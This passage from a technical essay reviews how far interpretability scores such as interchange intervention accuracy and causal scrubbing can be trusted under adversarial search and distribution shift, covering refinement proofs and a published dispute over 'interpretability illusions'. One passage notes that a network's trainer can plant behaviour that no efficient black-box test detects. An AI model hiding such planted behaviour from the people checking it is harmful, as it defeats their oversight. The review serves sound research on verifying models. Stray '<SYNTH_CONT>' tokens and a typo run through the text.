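| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 100% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The 100 percent figures are true by construction, because the procedure never removes a component without a proof. The figures for the other circuits depend on how the circuits were selected and which cases were counted. Agreement on three images is a very weak test compared with the thousands of pairs behind a typical IIA, so these results don't show how circuits selected on large samples would do. Hadad and colleagues also left out cases in which the verifier ran out of time. These were at most 5 percent of cases in the first experiment but 31 percent for CIFAR-10 in the second, where the true figure for zero patching could be from about 32 to 63 percent.

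The size of the neighbourhood matters even more. On MNIST, 46 percent of the sampled circuits held when each pixel value could change by 0.005, 19.2 percent at 0.01 and none at 0.05. At 0.05, the certified circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

The criterion for agreement also matters. The criterion closest to IIA's requires the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 73 percent of the sampled MNIST circuits met it.

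A certificate of this kind covers attackers who start from one of the three reference images and stay within the limit, but not someone who submits a fourth image. It is still a proof about infinitely many inputs, including the worst of them. The networks are tiny by current standards, and the computation needed for verification rises steeply with network size.

### The worst permitted swap

An adversary can also choose the interventions that test a hypothesis. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by making swaps that should be harmless if it is true. If part of a network computes only whether a number is at least 3, its activations on 5 and on 8 should be interchangeable. The experimenter replaces activations with those from randomly chosen equivalent inputs and checks whether the network's average loss changes.

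The average can stay the same even if the hypothesis is wrong, because errors cancel. Suppose a network should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but instead copies the first bit. A researcher hypothesises that it copies the second bit. The first bit is irrelevant under that hypothesis, so causal scrubbing replaces it with a random value.

| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Error | Error if the first bit flips |
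|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average error is 0.5 both before and after the swaps, so the false hypothesis passes perfectly. If an adversary chooses the worst permitted swap for each input, the network is wrong on all four inputs, the average error rises to 1, and the hypothesis fails.

Cancellation can also happen in a network that has learned most of its task, unlike the one in this example, which is no better than guessing. Suppose a network adds four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time, so the average error is still 2. An adversary would always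 replace the number with 1, which would raise the average error to 3.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in scores based on average loss, or on how much of a model's preference for the right answer a circuit recovers. For example, a circuit that recovers 140 percent of the preference on half of the prompts and 60 percent on the rest has an average recovery of 100 percent. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt would reveal the errors. IIA avoids this problem because it compares the network with the algorithm on each pair separately, so every failure lowers the score.

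An adversary can control causal scrubbing in two ways. In the weaker version, the adversary chooses which permitted swaps to make, but the replacements are still drawn at random. In the stronger version, the adversary also chooses each replacement, as in the examples above.

The average is not enough against an attacker, who can look for inputs on which noise in the network's behaviour changes its answer. There are still good reasons to report it alongside the maximum. Its defenders argue that a network's behaviour is partly noise, and that a hypothesis may correctly explain why the network usually does well without explaining every fluctuation. A maximum also gives little information about how wrong a hypothesis is, since one bad case can determine it.

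Researchers can sometimes explain the worst case as well as measure it. For the greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the largest divergences when the base had a late year, such as one ending in 94, and the source had a year ending in 01. Few completions are valid after 94 and almost all are valid after 01, so the two inputs require very different outputs. This explanation gives further reason to think the largest divergence they observed is close to the true worst case for the template.

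### Attackers with limits

Real attackers have a limited choice of inputs. They may have no access to the network's weights, a limited number of attempts and a filter that rejects strange inputs. If an attacker can only try ordinary inputs at random, the average determines the chance that each attempt succeeds. If 1 percent of inputs fail, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. If one in a million fails, the chance is only 0.1 percent even with 1,000 attempts.

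Attackers who can search do better, but they aren't guaranteed to succeed either. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Attackers therefore use searches like gradient descent, which can miss errors. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks for certain mathematically simple input distributions, but this result doesn't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

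The limits on search also apply to defenders. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant differences in its behaviour that no efficient black-box test will find.

A failed attack is still evidence that a network lacks the kind of failure the attack looks for. Suppose a tester thinks the network is equally likely to have such a failure or not, and the attack would find an existing failure 90 percent of the time. If the attack finds nothing, the probability of a failure drops from 50 percent to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. If the attack would find an existing failure only half of the time, the probability drops to about 33 percent.

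The strength of this evidence depends on how good the attack is, and testers have often overestimated that. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had made attacks fail by disrupting the gradients the attacks follow, without removing the errors. None of these defences reduced the error rate in Gaussian noise. When a network makes fewer errors in noise, its inputs usually also lie farther from the nearest error, so testing in noise is an easy way to check whether a defence has removed failures or only made them harder to find. The check is not always reliable, however, because one MNIST network became more resistant to small changes without improving in noise.

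In the sphere experiments, the search found no errors in networks trained in fewer than 100 dimensions, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that this does not show that none exist. They could check the network with an ellipsoid boundary from its coefficients, without a search. When they trained it on 50 million points instead of one million, all 500 coefficients were in the permitted range, which proves that it classifies every point on both spheres correctly.

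## What does the score say once the distribution shifts?

A score measured on one distribution of inputs may not hold on another, even if nobody is trying to make the network fail. Users may write longer prompts than the researchers did, or write in another language. Researchers may also change which swaps they test, and the swaps can produce unfamiliar activations. Simple bounds limit how far the score can fall, but they require information about the new distribution that researchers seldom have.

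### Two limits on the new failure rate

Suppose first that each test uses a single input x, as in an ordinary comparison of outputs. Let p(x) be its probability under the evaluation distribution and q(x) its probability after the shift, and let F be the set of inputs that fail. If no input becomes more than W times as likely, then q(x) ≤ W·p(x) for every x, so

new failure rate = Σ_{x in F} q(x) ≤ W · Σ_{x in F} p(x) = Wε.

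In an interchange test that draws the base b and source s independently, the pair (b, s) has probability p(b)·p(s) before the shift and q(b)·q(s) after it. If the shift makes no input more than W times as likely, the pair's new probability is at most W²·p(b)·p(s). A failure rate of ε before the shift can therefore rise to at most W²ε. If only the bases shift, the limit is Wε.

| W | One input shifts, 95% | One input shifts, 99% | Both shift, 95% | Both shift, 99% |
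|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 15% | 3% | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 25% | 5% | 100% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

An IIA of 99 percent guarantees nothing about accuracy after a shift that can make some inputs ten times as likely in both positions of a pair. For example, suppose that 10 percent of inputs are unusual and that a test fails exactly when both inputs in the pair are unusual, which is true of 1 percent of pairs. If the shift makes every input unusual, every test fails.

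Other patterns of failure are less dangerous. If 1 percent of bases fail with every source and no other pair fails, a tenfold shift can raise the failure rate only to 10 percent. When only the bases shift, a researcher with the raw results can calculate a tighter bound than the general one by averaging the failure rates of the 1/W of bases that fail most often. If every base fails with exactly 1 percent of sources, the failure rate stays at 1 percent however the bases shift.

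Another bound uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. Applied to the set F, it limits the new failure rate on single inputs to ε + d. For pairs, imagine drawing an old and a new base together so that they are identical with probability 1 − d, and doing the same for the sources. Both match with probability (1 − d)², so the new failure rate is at most

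ε + 1 − (1 − d)² = ε + 2d − d².

Both bounds always hold, so a researcher can use the lower one. Which is lower depends on the shift. These are the limits for pairs at an IIA of 99 percent:

| Shift | W | d | Limit from W | Limit from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the inputs disappear and the rest become twice as likely | 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 76% |
| A rare kind of input grows from 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.009 | 100% | 2.8% |
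| A completely new kind makes up 5% of inputs | infinite | 0.05 | 100% | 10.8% |

### Why W and d are usually unknown

To calculate W or d, a researcher needs the probability of every input under both distributions. A researcher can work these out for prompts generated from a template, but not for all the prompts that the public might type. Samples don't help much, because two sets of 1,000 long prompts will usually have no prompt in common, even if they come from the same distribution.

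A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart can show that the distributions differ. If it is right on a fraction a of a balanced test set, d is at least about 2a − 1. But the guarantee requires an upper limit on d, and a classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't provide one, because it may be a poor classifier. W is even harder to limit, since it is infinite if even one input that is possible after the shift was impossible in the evaluation.

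Researchers do know d when they create the shift by filtering. Many evaluations keep only the inputs the model answers correctly, or the range on which it does well, because there is little point in explaining how a model performs a task it can't do. If the filter removes a fraction r of the inputs, the distance between the filtered and full distributions is exactly r. For a model that is right 85 percent of the time, an IIA of 99 percent on pairs of inputs it answers correctly allows a failure rate of up to about 29 percent on pairs drawn from all inputs.

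### The same inputs with different swaps

The interventions can shift while the inputs stay the same. Researchers choose the distribution of interventions, so they can calculate W, but W is often enormous. For example, heavier swapping lowered the score of Asiaee's reduced digit network from 0.990 to 0.689. That change makes a typical set of swaps about 10⁵⁷ times as likely as before, so the bound guarantees nothing.

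The choice of variable to swap can matter as much. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests a published algorithm for the indirect-object task on GPT-2, using 200 prompt pairs in each of three runs. Swapping the output variable, which the algorithm assigns to attention heads that copy the chosen name, gives an IIA of 0.995. The IIA is only 0.645 for an intermediate variable, which is assigned to heads that steer the model away from the repeated name.

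A researcher who swapped the two variables equally often would report an accuracy of 0.82, or a failure rate of 18 percent. Testing only the intermediate variable makes swaps of that variable twice as likely, so the failure rate could rise to at most 36 percent. The actual rate is 35.5 percent.

The score on the output variable is also of little use for telling models apart. After extra training designed to concentrate the circuit, the model scored 0.930 on the intermediate variable but still scored 0.995 on the output variable.

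Interchange tests also leave out many interventions, because they cover only states built from the network's own runs. For this reason, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats interchange abstraction as weaker than abstraction under arbitrary interventions. Someone who steers a model by amplifying an activation far beyond its usual range therefore can't rely on IIA, no matter how high it is.

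### Changed prompts on Alpaca

The bounds describe the worst case, and a real alignment may still hold after a shift for which they guarantee nothing. An early example is *Interpretability at Scale*, which tested alignments on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Alpaca was instructed to answer "yes" if a price lay between a lower and an upper limit, and "no" otherwise. One hypothesised algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the price is above the lower limit. Another has a second variable for the upper limit.

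| Algorithm and test | Alpaca's accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, original prompts | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Lower bound, map fitted and tested on $5.49 to $8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lower bound, same map tested on $2.51 to $5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both bounds, original prompts | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Both bounds, irrelevant text added before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Both bounds, "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
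| Both bounds, only prompts that Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Both bounds, only prompts that Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The prompts for the two price ranges don't overlap, so W is infinite and d is 1. Yet the map transferred without loss, presumably because it picks out whether the price exceeds the bound and not what the bound is. The changed prompts also helped expose spurious alignments, since an alignment that scored up to 69 percent on a network with random weights fell to zero on all the changed prompts.

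These results are encouraging but limited. Each IIA is the highest over all the layers and text positions tested, so it is probably somewhat inflated. The new prompts barely affected Alpaca's own accuracy, so the tests provide little evidence about shifts that confuse the model. The experiments also used only gaps of $2.50 to $7.50 between the two bounds, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range.

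The last row comes from 1,000 examples that Alpaca answered wrongly. Its IIA of 0.71 is well below 0.88, but a random map scores only about 0.50 for this algorithm on the original prompts. *Interpretability at Scale* suggests that Alpaca may use the same mechanism on the examples it gets wrong and narrowly miss the right answer.

### Circuits on variants of a task

Circuits have transferred less reliably. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. They searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant and tested it on 200 prompts from other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on the new variant than the circuit found on that variant, by more than sampling noise could explain.

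They compared 136 pairs of variants across three language models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. The test is strict, because even a modest shortfall counts as a failure, but some of the drops were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's preference for the right answer there, but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth. In the simplest task, completing a repeated sequence, both circuits transferred in all nine pairs.

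Mixing tasks in the evaluation distribution can produce a circuit that covers more of them, but this doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for them all. Rai and colleagues found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic, where 1 is full recovery of the model's preference and 0 is none. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. Most of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it was largely a combination of them.

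### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

A hypothesis can fail after a shift because it leaves out details that familiar inputs don't require. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) studied this with simplified copies of networks. They trained small two-layer networks to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket still open. Its second layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position with a vector for each earlier one.

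The researchers recorded 32-dimensional vectors from 1,000 training sequences, found the directions in which the vectors varied most and discarded the rest. With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 percent of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it.

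The simplified vectors captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These were enough for familiar patterns, but the original network relied on finer distinctions to handle new ones. The directions used for the simplification came from training data, so a feature that varied little in that data was likely to be lost, even if it mattered for other inputs.

Another simplification made the network look better than it was. The original network spreads its attention over several earlier brackets, but Friedman and colleagues made a copy that attends only to the highest-scoring one. The copy matched the original on new patterns of familiar depth. On deeper nesting, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time.

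A similar gap appeared in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified networks matched the originals' predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy such words, reduced the match rate on them to 75 percent for Java and to as little as 61 percent for the other languages.

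These experiments simplified small networks one component at a time and did not include interchange interventions. They are still a good reason not to assume that a hypothesis with a high IIA on familiar inputs includes everything the network needs for unfamiliar ones.

### Activations that no ordinary input produces

A swap between two ordinary inputs can create a state that no ordinary run produces, as in the Boolean network's six failures. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps create such states in almost any network.

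Suppose the network's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. One input gives activations (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that avoid this are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured activations after three common kinds of intervention on language models, including the swaps on Alpaca. In each case, these activations were farther from the ordinary ones than a comparison set of ordinary activations was.

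An unusual state is often harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of an activation, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect on the output, even if 5 never occurs naturally alongside the other activations. But a swap can also activate a mechanism that is silent on ordinary inputs. One of their examples has four activations and the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

where the sign of y determines the answer. On every ordinary input h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel, and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄. Take a base with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and a source with (3, 3, −1, −1). Their outputs are 1 and −1. Swapping only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, so the answer changes to that of the source. A researcher who believed that h₂ carried the decision would count this as a success, although h₂ makes no difference to the answer on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues think such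 exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

Unusual activations can also cause failures that appear only in a new context. In another of their constructed networks, a patched state gives the expected answer while a context value is below 0.75. Above that, the answer changes to a third class, which no ordinary state produces until the value exceeds 1. If the evaluation includes only context values below 0.75, every such test succeeds.

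Grant and colleagues built an artificial ten-class task to test whether unusual activations predict poor transfer. They fitted an alignment map on four classes and tested it on four others that were spaced differently. They fitted some maps with a penalty that pulled each swapped activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the same variable values. Maps fitted with this penalty alone scored higher on the new classes than maps fitted only to produce the expected outputs.

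Over 30 runs, the distance between swapped and ordinary activations in training accounted for 73 percent of the variance in IIA on the new classes. An increase of 0.1 in that distance was associated with a drop in IIA of about 3.4 percentage points. But the 30 runs used only three fitting methods, so differences between the methods may explain much of the correlation. On Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering IIA, so it is a reasonable precaution.

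### Variables that predict the model's errors

An alignment that has found a variable the model uses should help predict when the model will go wrong on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They located the variables on familiar prompts, then copied a variable's activations from each new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the outputs usually changed as expected under the algorithm, they predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was correct. They call this counterfactual simulation.

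They changed the prompts for each of five tasks in two ways, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. One comparison method uses the model's confidence in its answer, and another trains a classifier on the activations at the last word or symbol of the prompt.

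| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Classifier on last activations | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
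| Instruction following, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was greatest on tasks with a well-understood algorithm and small on multiple-choice questions, which cover many subjects and share little beyond their format.

This is the strongest evidence here that a good alignment is useful after a shift, because the changed prompts did confuse the model. But the method runs new swaps for every new prompt, so it doesn't show that the original IIA carries over. Huang and colleagues also found that a higher IIA went with better predictions, but that this relationship disappeared near 100 percent. Some alignments in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly. They attribute this to the model computing those early variables easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. So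 an alignment with an IIA of 99 percent isn't necessarily a better guide to new inputs than one with 95 percent.

### Stating the condition

A claim is safer if it states which inputs it covers. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and copies x₁ to its output through a hidden unit. A false hypothesis is that the hidden unit copies x₂. If the evaluation distribution contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), all four swaps of the hidden unit succeed. With all four possible inputs, a swap succeeds only if the source input has x₁ = x₂, so 8 of 16 swaps succeed and the IIA falls from 100 to 50 percent.

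When x₁ = x₂, the hypothesis predicts every output correctly, and users can check this condition on each new input. It is still a poor explanation because it identifies the wrong cause, and changing x₂ would not change the output.

Swapping the hidden unit between (0, 0) and (1, 1) can never show that the condition is necessary, but swapping x₂ alone would, because it creates the input (0, 1). States that never occur naturally can mislead researchers, as in Grant and colleagues' examples, but they can also help distinguish two hypotheses that ordinary inputs can't.

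A finite set of tests can't establish how a network behaves on other inputs without some further assumption. For any hypothesis that holds on n tested inputs, it is possible to build a network that follows it on those inputs and nowhere else. For example, if the tested inputs are numbered 1 to n, the network could receive each input's number as an extra input and add 1 to its answer whenever that number is greater than n.

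Researchers can search their test results for suitable conditions. Li and colleagues look for regions of the input space where every pair of inputs passes the interchange test for every variable. In the example above, the largest such region consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1), which suggests the condition x₁ = x₂. For Alpaca, the restriction that the bounds differ by $2.50 to $7.50 is already a condition of this kind and should be reported with the score.

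Refinement proofs use conditions too, called invariants, but they also prove that the program never violates them. Users choose a language model's inputs, so a condition on those inputs holds only if someone checks or filters them.

### Fitting the map to a neighbourhood of distributions

Researchers can also fit the map to many distributions at once. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this for causal models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus random noise. A shift is a change in the noise distribution. Their map is a matrix T that converts the detailed model's variables into the simple model's. They choose T to minimise the worst average error over all noise distributions within a certain distance of the observed ones.

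The method uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, it stays small if every value changes slightly. The fitting algorithm alternates between moving the noise, within the permitted distance, to increase the error and adjusting T to reduce it.

Let Z be the mismatch between the two models on the observed data. Let r_L and r_H be the total distances by which the noise may move in the detailed and the simple model, and let ‖T‖ be the most by which T can stretch a vector. For every shift within those limits, the average squared error is at most the average, over interventions, of

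(‖Z‖ + r_H + r_L·‖T‖)².

If the mismatch is 3 under every intervention, both limits are 1, and ‖T‖ is 2, then the squared error can rise from 9 to at most 36. The guarantee covers every distribution in the chosen neighbourhood and none outside it. It bounds only the average error over interventions, so one intervention can have a much larger error than the rest.

Felekis and colleagues prove that a large enough neighbourhood contains the true distribution with high probability. When there are many variables, its radius shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. With d > 2 variables, halving the radius takes about 2ᵈ times as much data, which is 64 times as much for six variables and more than 10²³⁰ times as much for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's activations.

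In tests on simulated linear models, the robust map was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one when no data had shifted, and more accurate once enough of it had shifted. On fully corrupted data from battery manufacturing, the average error was 297 for the robust map and 320 for the same method without robustness, a small difference given how much both varied between runs. On images of coloured digits, the error was 215 for the robust map, 22,201 for the same method without robustness, and 471 for the best of the other methods.

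The choice of radius greatly affected the error. For the coloured digits, the formula gave a radius of about 62, but a radius of 20 reduced the error from 215 to 48. Felekis and colleagues found the better radius by comparing results on the shifted data, which a researcher preparing for an unknown shift would not have.

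## Would a score of 100 percent on every pair amount to a refinement proof?

Suppose a network has finitely many inputs, and a researcher tests every ordered pair of them and finds an IIA of 100 percent. Because no pair is left untested, the result has no sampling error and is a proof by enumeration, as it was for the hand-built shape network. It still proves something different from a refinement proof, because the two methods examine different states and use the map for different purposes.

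### Reachable states and swapped states

A refinement proof covers only reachable states, but most interchange tests create states that no ordinary run produces. In the Boolean network that scored 81.25 percent, H₁ and H₂ each take four values over the four inputs, so swaps can combine them in 16 ways, only four of which occur in ordinary runs.

| Combinations of H₁ and H₂ | Number | Relevant to refinement | Relevant to IIA |
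|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by ordinary runs | 4 | Yes, all correct | Yes, all correct |
| Produced only by swaps | 12 | No | Yes, 3 incorrect |
| All others | Infinitely many | No | No |

This network refines the algorithm "V₁ and V₂" despite its imperfect score. The refinement mapping sets V₁ to True when H₁ is at least 0.45, and V₂ to True when H₂ is at least 0.5. On all four reachable states, the mapping gives the right values of V₁ and V₂, and the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

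A perfect score on every pair proves that the network's most probable answer is right on each input, because the pairs include each input as both base and source. For the shape network, 81 of the 6,561 single-variable tests are of this kind, and they would be enough to prove that its answers match the algorithm's. The other 6,480 test swaps between different inputs, which a refinement proof doesn't cover.

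But a refinement proof may cover behaviour that IIA doesn't measure, so neither claim implies the other. A network that counts by predicting the next number might give the right number a probability of 99 percent on every input and after every swap. Its IIA would be 100 percent, because IIA scores only the most probable answer. If the surrounding program picked each number at random according to the network's probabilities, only 37 percent of 100-step executions would be free of errors, so the system wouldn't refine a specification that requires correct counting.

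A perfect score on every pair does not establish causal abstraction in its strictest sense either, because interchange tests use only activations from the network's own runs. Sutter and colleagues call the weaker notion, which is limited to such activations, "input-restricted". Their definition allows the run that supplies the activations to contain a swap, so even input-restricted abstraction can require more tests than one swap for every pair.

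### Two uses of a map

A refinement proof shows that the specification allows every visible behaviour of the program. The mapping f doesn't appear in this conclusion. It is only a witness, which the verifier supplies to prove theLHS claim, and any f that meets the conditions will do. Because f has to leave the visible part of the state unchanged, it can't map a wrong output to a correct one.

Suppose a program keeps its input in memory and always gives the right answer at the right time. The verifier could choose an f that ignores the program's intermediate work, runs the specification on the stored input for the same number of steps, and returns the resulting state. This f reveals nothing about how the program works, but the proof is still valid. Allowing more kinds of f makes a proof easier to find without weakening its conclusion.

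Interpretability researchers can already see the network's outputs and want to know how it produces them. A claim such as "these activations hold the carried digit" includes the map. If researchers claim only that some map exists, each new kind of map they allow makes the claim easier to satisfy and less informative.

The verifier uses the refinement mapping f only to read the program's state. In an interchange test, the experimenter uses the alignment map to read a variable from the activations and its inverse to turn the altered variables back into activations. A flexible enough map can perform much of the algorithm's computation in these two steps.

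### Any algorithm that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. It states that any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions, provided that the alignment map can be any invertible function within each layer:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
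3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks. They prove, ignoring rounding, that assumption 2 almost surely holds for transformers (the architecture of most language models) with random weights. They acknowledge that assumption 3 can fail in theory, but language models with large vocabularies still seem able to produce every word.

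A small example shows why the theorem works. It has 10,000 inputs and an algorithm with one variable, V, which is True or False. Each input produces different activations, so a map can identify the input from them, compute V, and store V in one coordinate and the input's identity in the others. Swapping V's coordinate between two runs can then produce a combination such as "input 37, V = False". There are 20,000 such combinations, and ordinary runs produce half of them. The inverse map can translate each of the other 10,000 into activations that no ordinary run produces and that make the network give the required answer. The map then contains both the algorithm and a table of its answers, and the network only has to output them.

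Under the first four assumptions, a map with a perfect score on every pair therefore exists if and only if the network solves the task. The "only if" part follows from the pairs in which base and source are the same. So if researchers allow every invertible map, the existence of a perfect one shows only that the network's answers are right, which they could have checked directly. The map's existence gives no reason to prefer one correct algorithm over another.

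The experiments used reversible neural networks as flexible maps. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of shapes, non-linear maps gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. Linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, a difference that had looked like evidence about where the network handles the comparisons. The most complex maps also scored over 80 percent on a version of the network with random weights.

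The Pythia experiments show the same contrast during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the indirect-object task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map reached a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

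Testing every pair would rule out models that can't do the task. A sampled score can easily miss their wrong answers, because so few pairs have the same base and source. But testing every pair wouldn't help with networks that solve the task, which are the ones the theorem covers.

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and their trained maps failed when the test sentences contained new names. On the shapes task, an algorithm whose only variable copies the first shape scored about 50 percent with every kind of map, a result they attribute to the limited capacity of their reversible networks. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to a claim that rests on a simple map and holds on new inputs.

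### The dispute over linear maps

Restricting the maps to rotations or other linear functions blocks the general construction, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden activations. On input x, they are

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃.

The network simply copies its input. On ordinary runs h₃ carries the number, h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always zero. Now swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a source x′ into a base x. The activations become

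((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, for example, the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The result matches the source for every pair of numbers, although the swap never touched h₃. It used h₁, which differs between inputs but is disconnected from the output, to activate h₂, which is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

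They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, where the variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in an MLP layer (a block that processes each word's activations separately). Earlier research had found that this layer contributes little to the task. For comparison, they found another direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name a swap removed, and what share of answers switched to the other name. A removal above 100 percent means the preference reversed on average.

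| Part swapped | MLP layer: preference removed | MLP layer: answers switched | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activations that can't influence the output on their own. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the part that Makelov and colleagues classed as disconnected. The residual stream result is a good example of a linear map that passes a check beyond IIA.

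Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They regard an IIA of 4.2 percent, for a model that gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right, as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can change a lot while behaviour stays the same. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size still matters, because several components often share a signal, and three such components together would switch the answer.

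Wu and colleagues are right that nobody would accept an alignment with an IIA of 4.2 percent, so we can learn little from the GPT-2 result about networks with high scores. The copying network is more relevant because it passes on every pair.

For that network, Wu and colleagues argue that the test for illusions also rejects h₃, the direction that both sides consider genuine. When they remove the disconnected part of h₃ and swap what remains, the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 percent of the effect is lost. This figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Makelov and colleagues scale such vectors to length 1 before swapping. Scaling this one restores the full effect and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss even larger.

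However, neither version of the test singles out the disputed direction in this network. With scaling, that direction also keeps its full effect, and without scaling it keeps 40 percent, twice as much as h₃.

Their other argument is stronger. The network's computation can be written as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. If the hidden layer is rotated, the disputed direction takes over the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example, but say such a rotation in a real network would have to mix activations from separate components.

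Wu and colleagues defend causal abstraction, but they concede that it can't establish that two systems have the same structure. It can only establish that a known set of interventions doesn't distinguish them, and this is all that a perfect score proves.

### Parasite features

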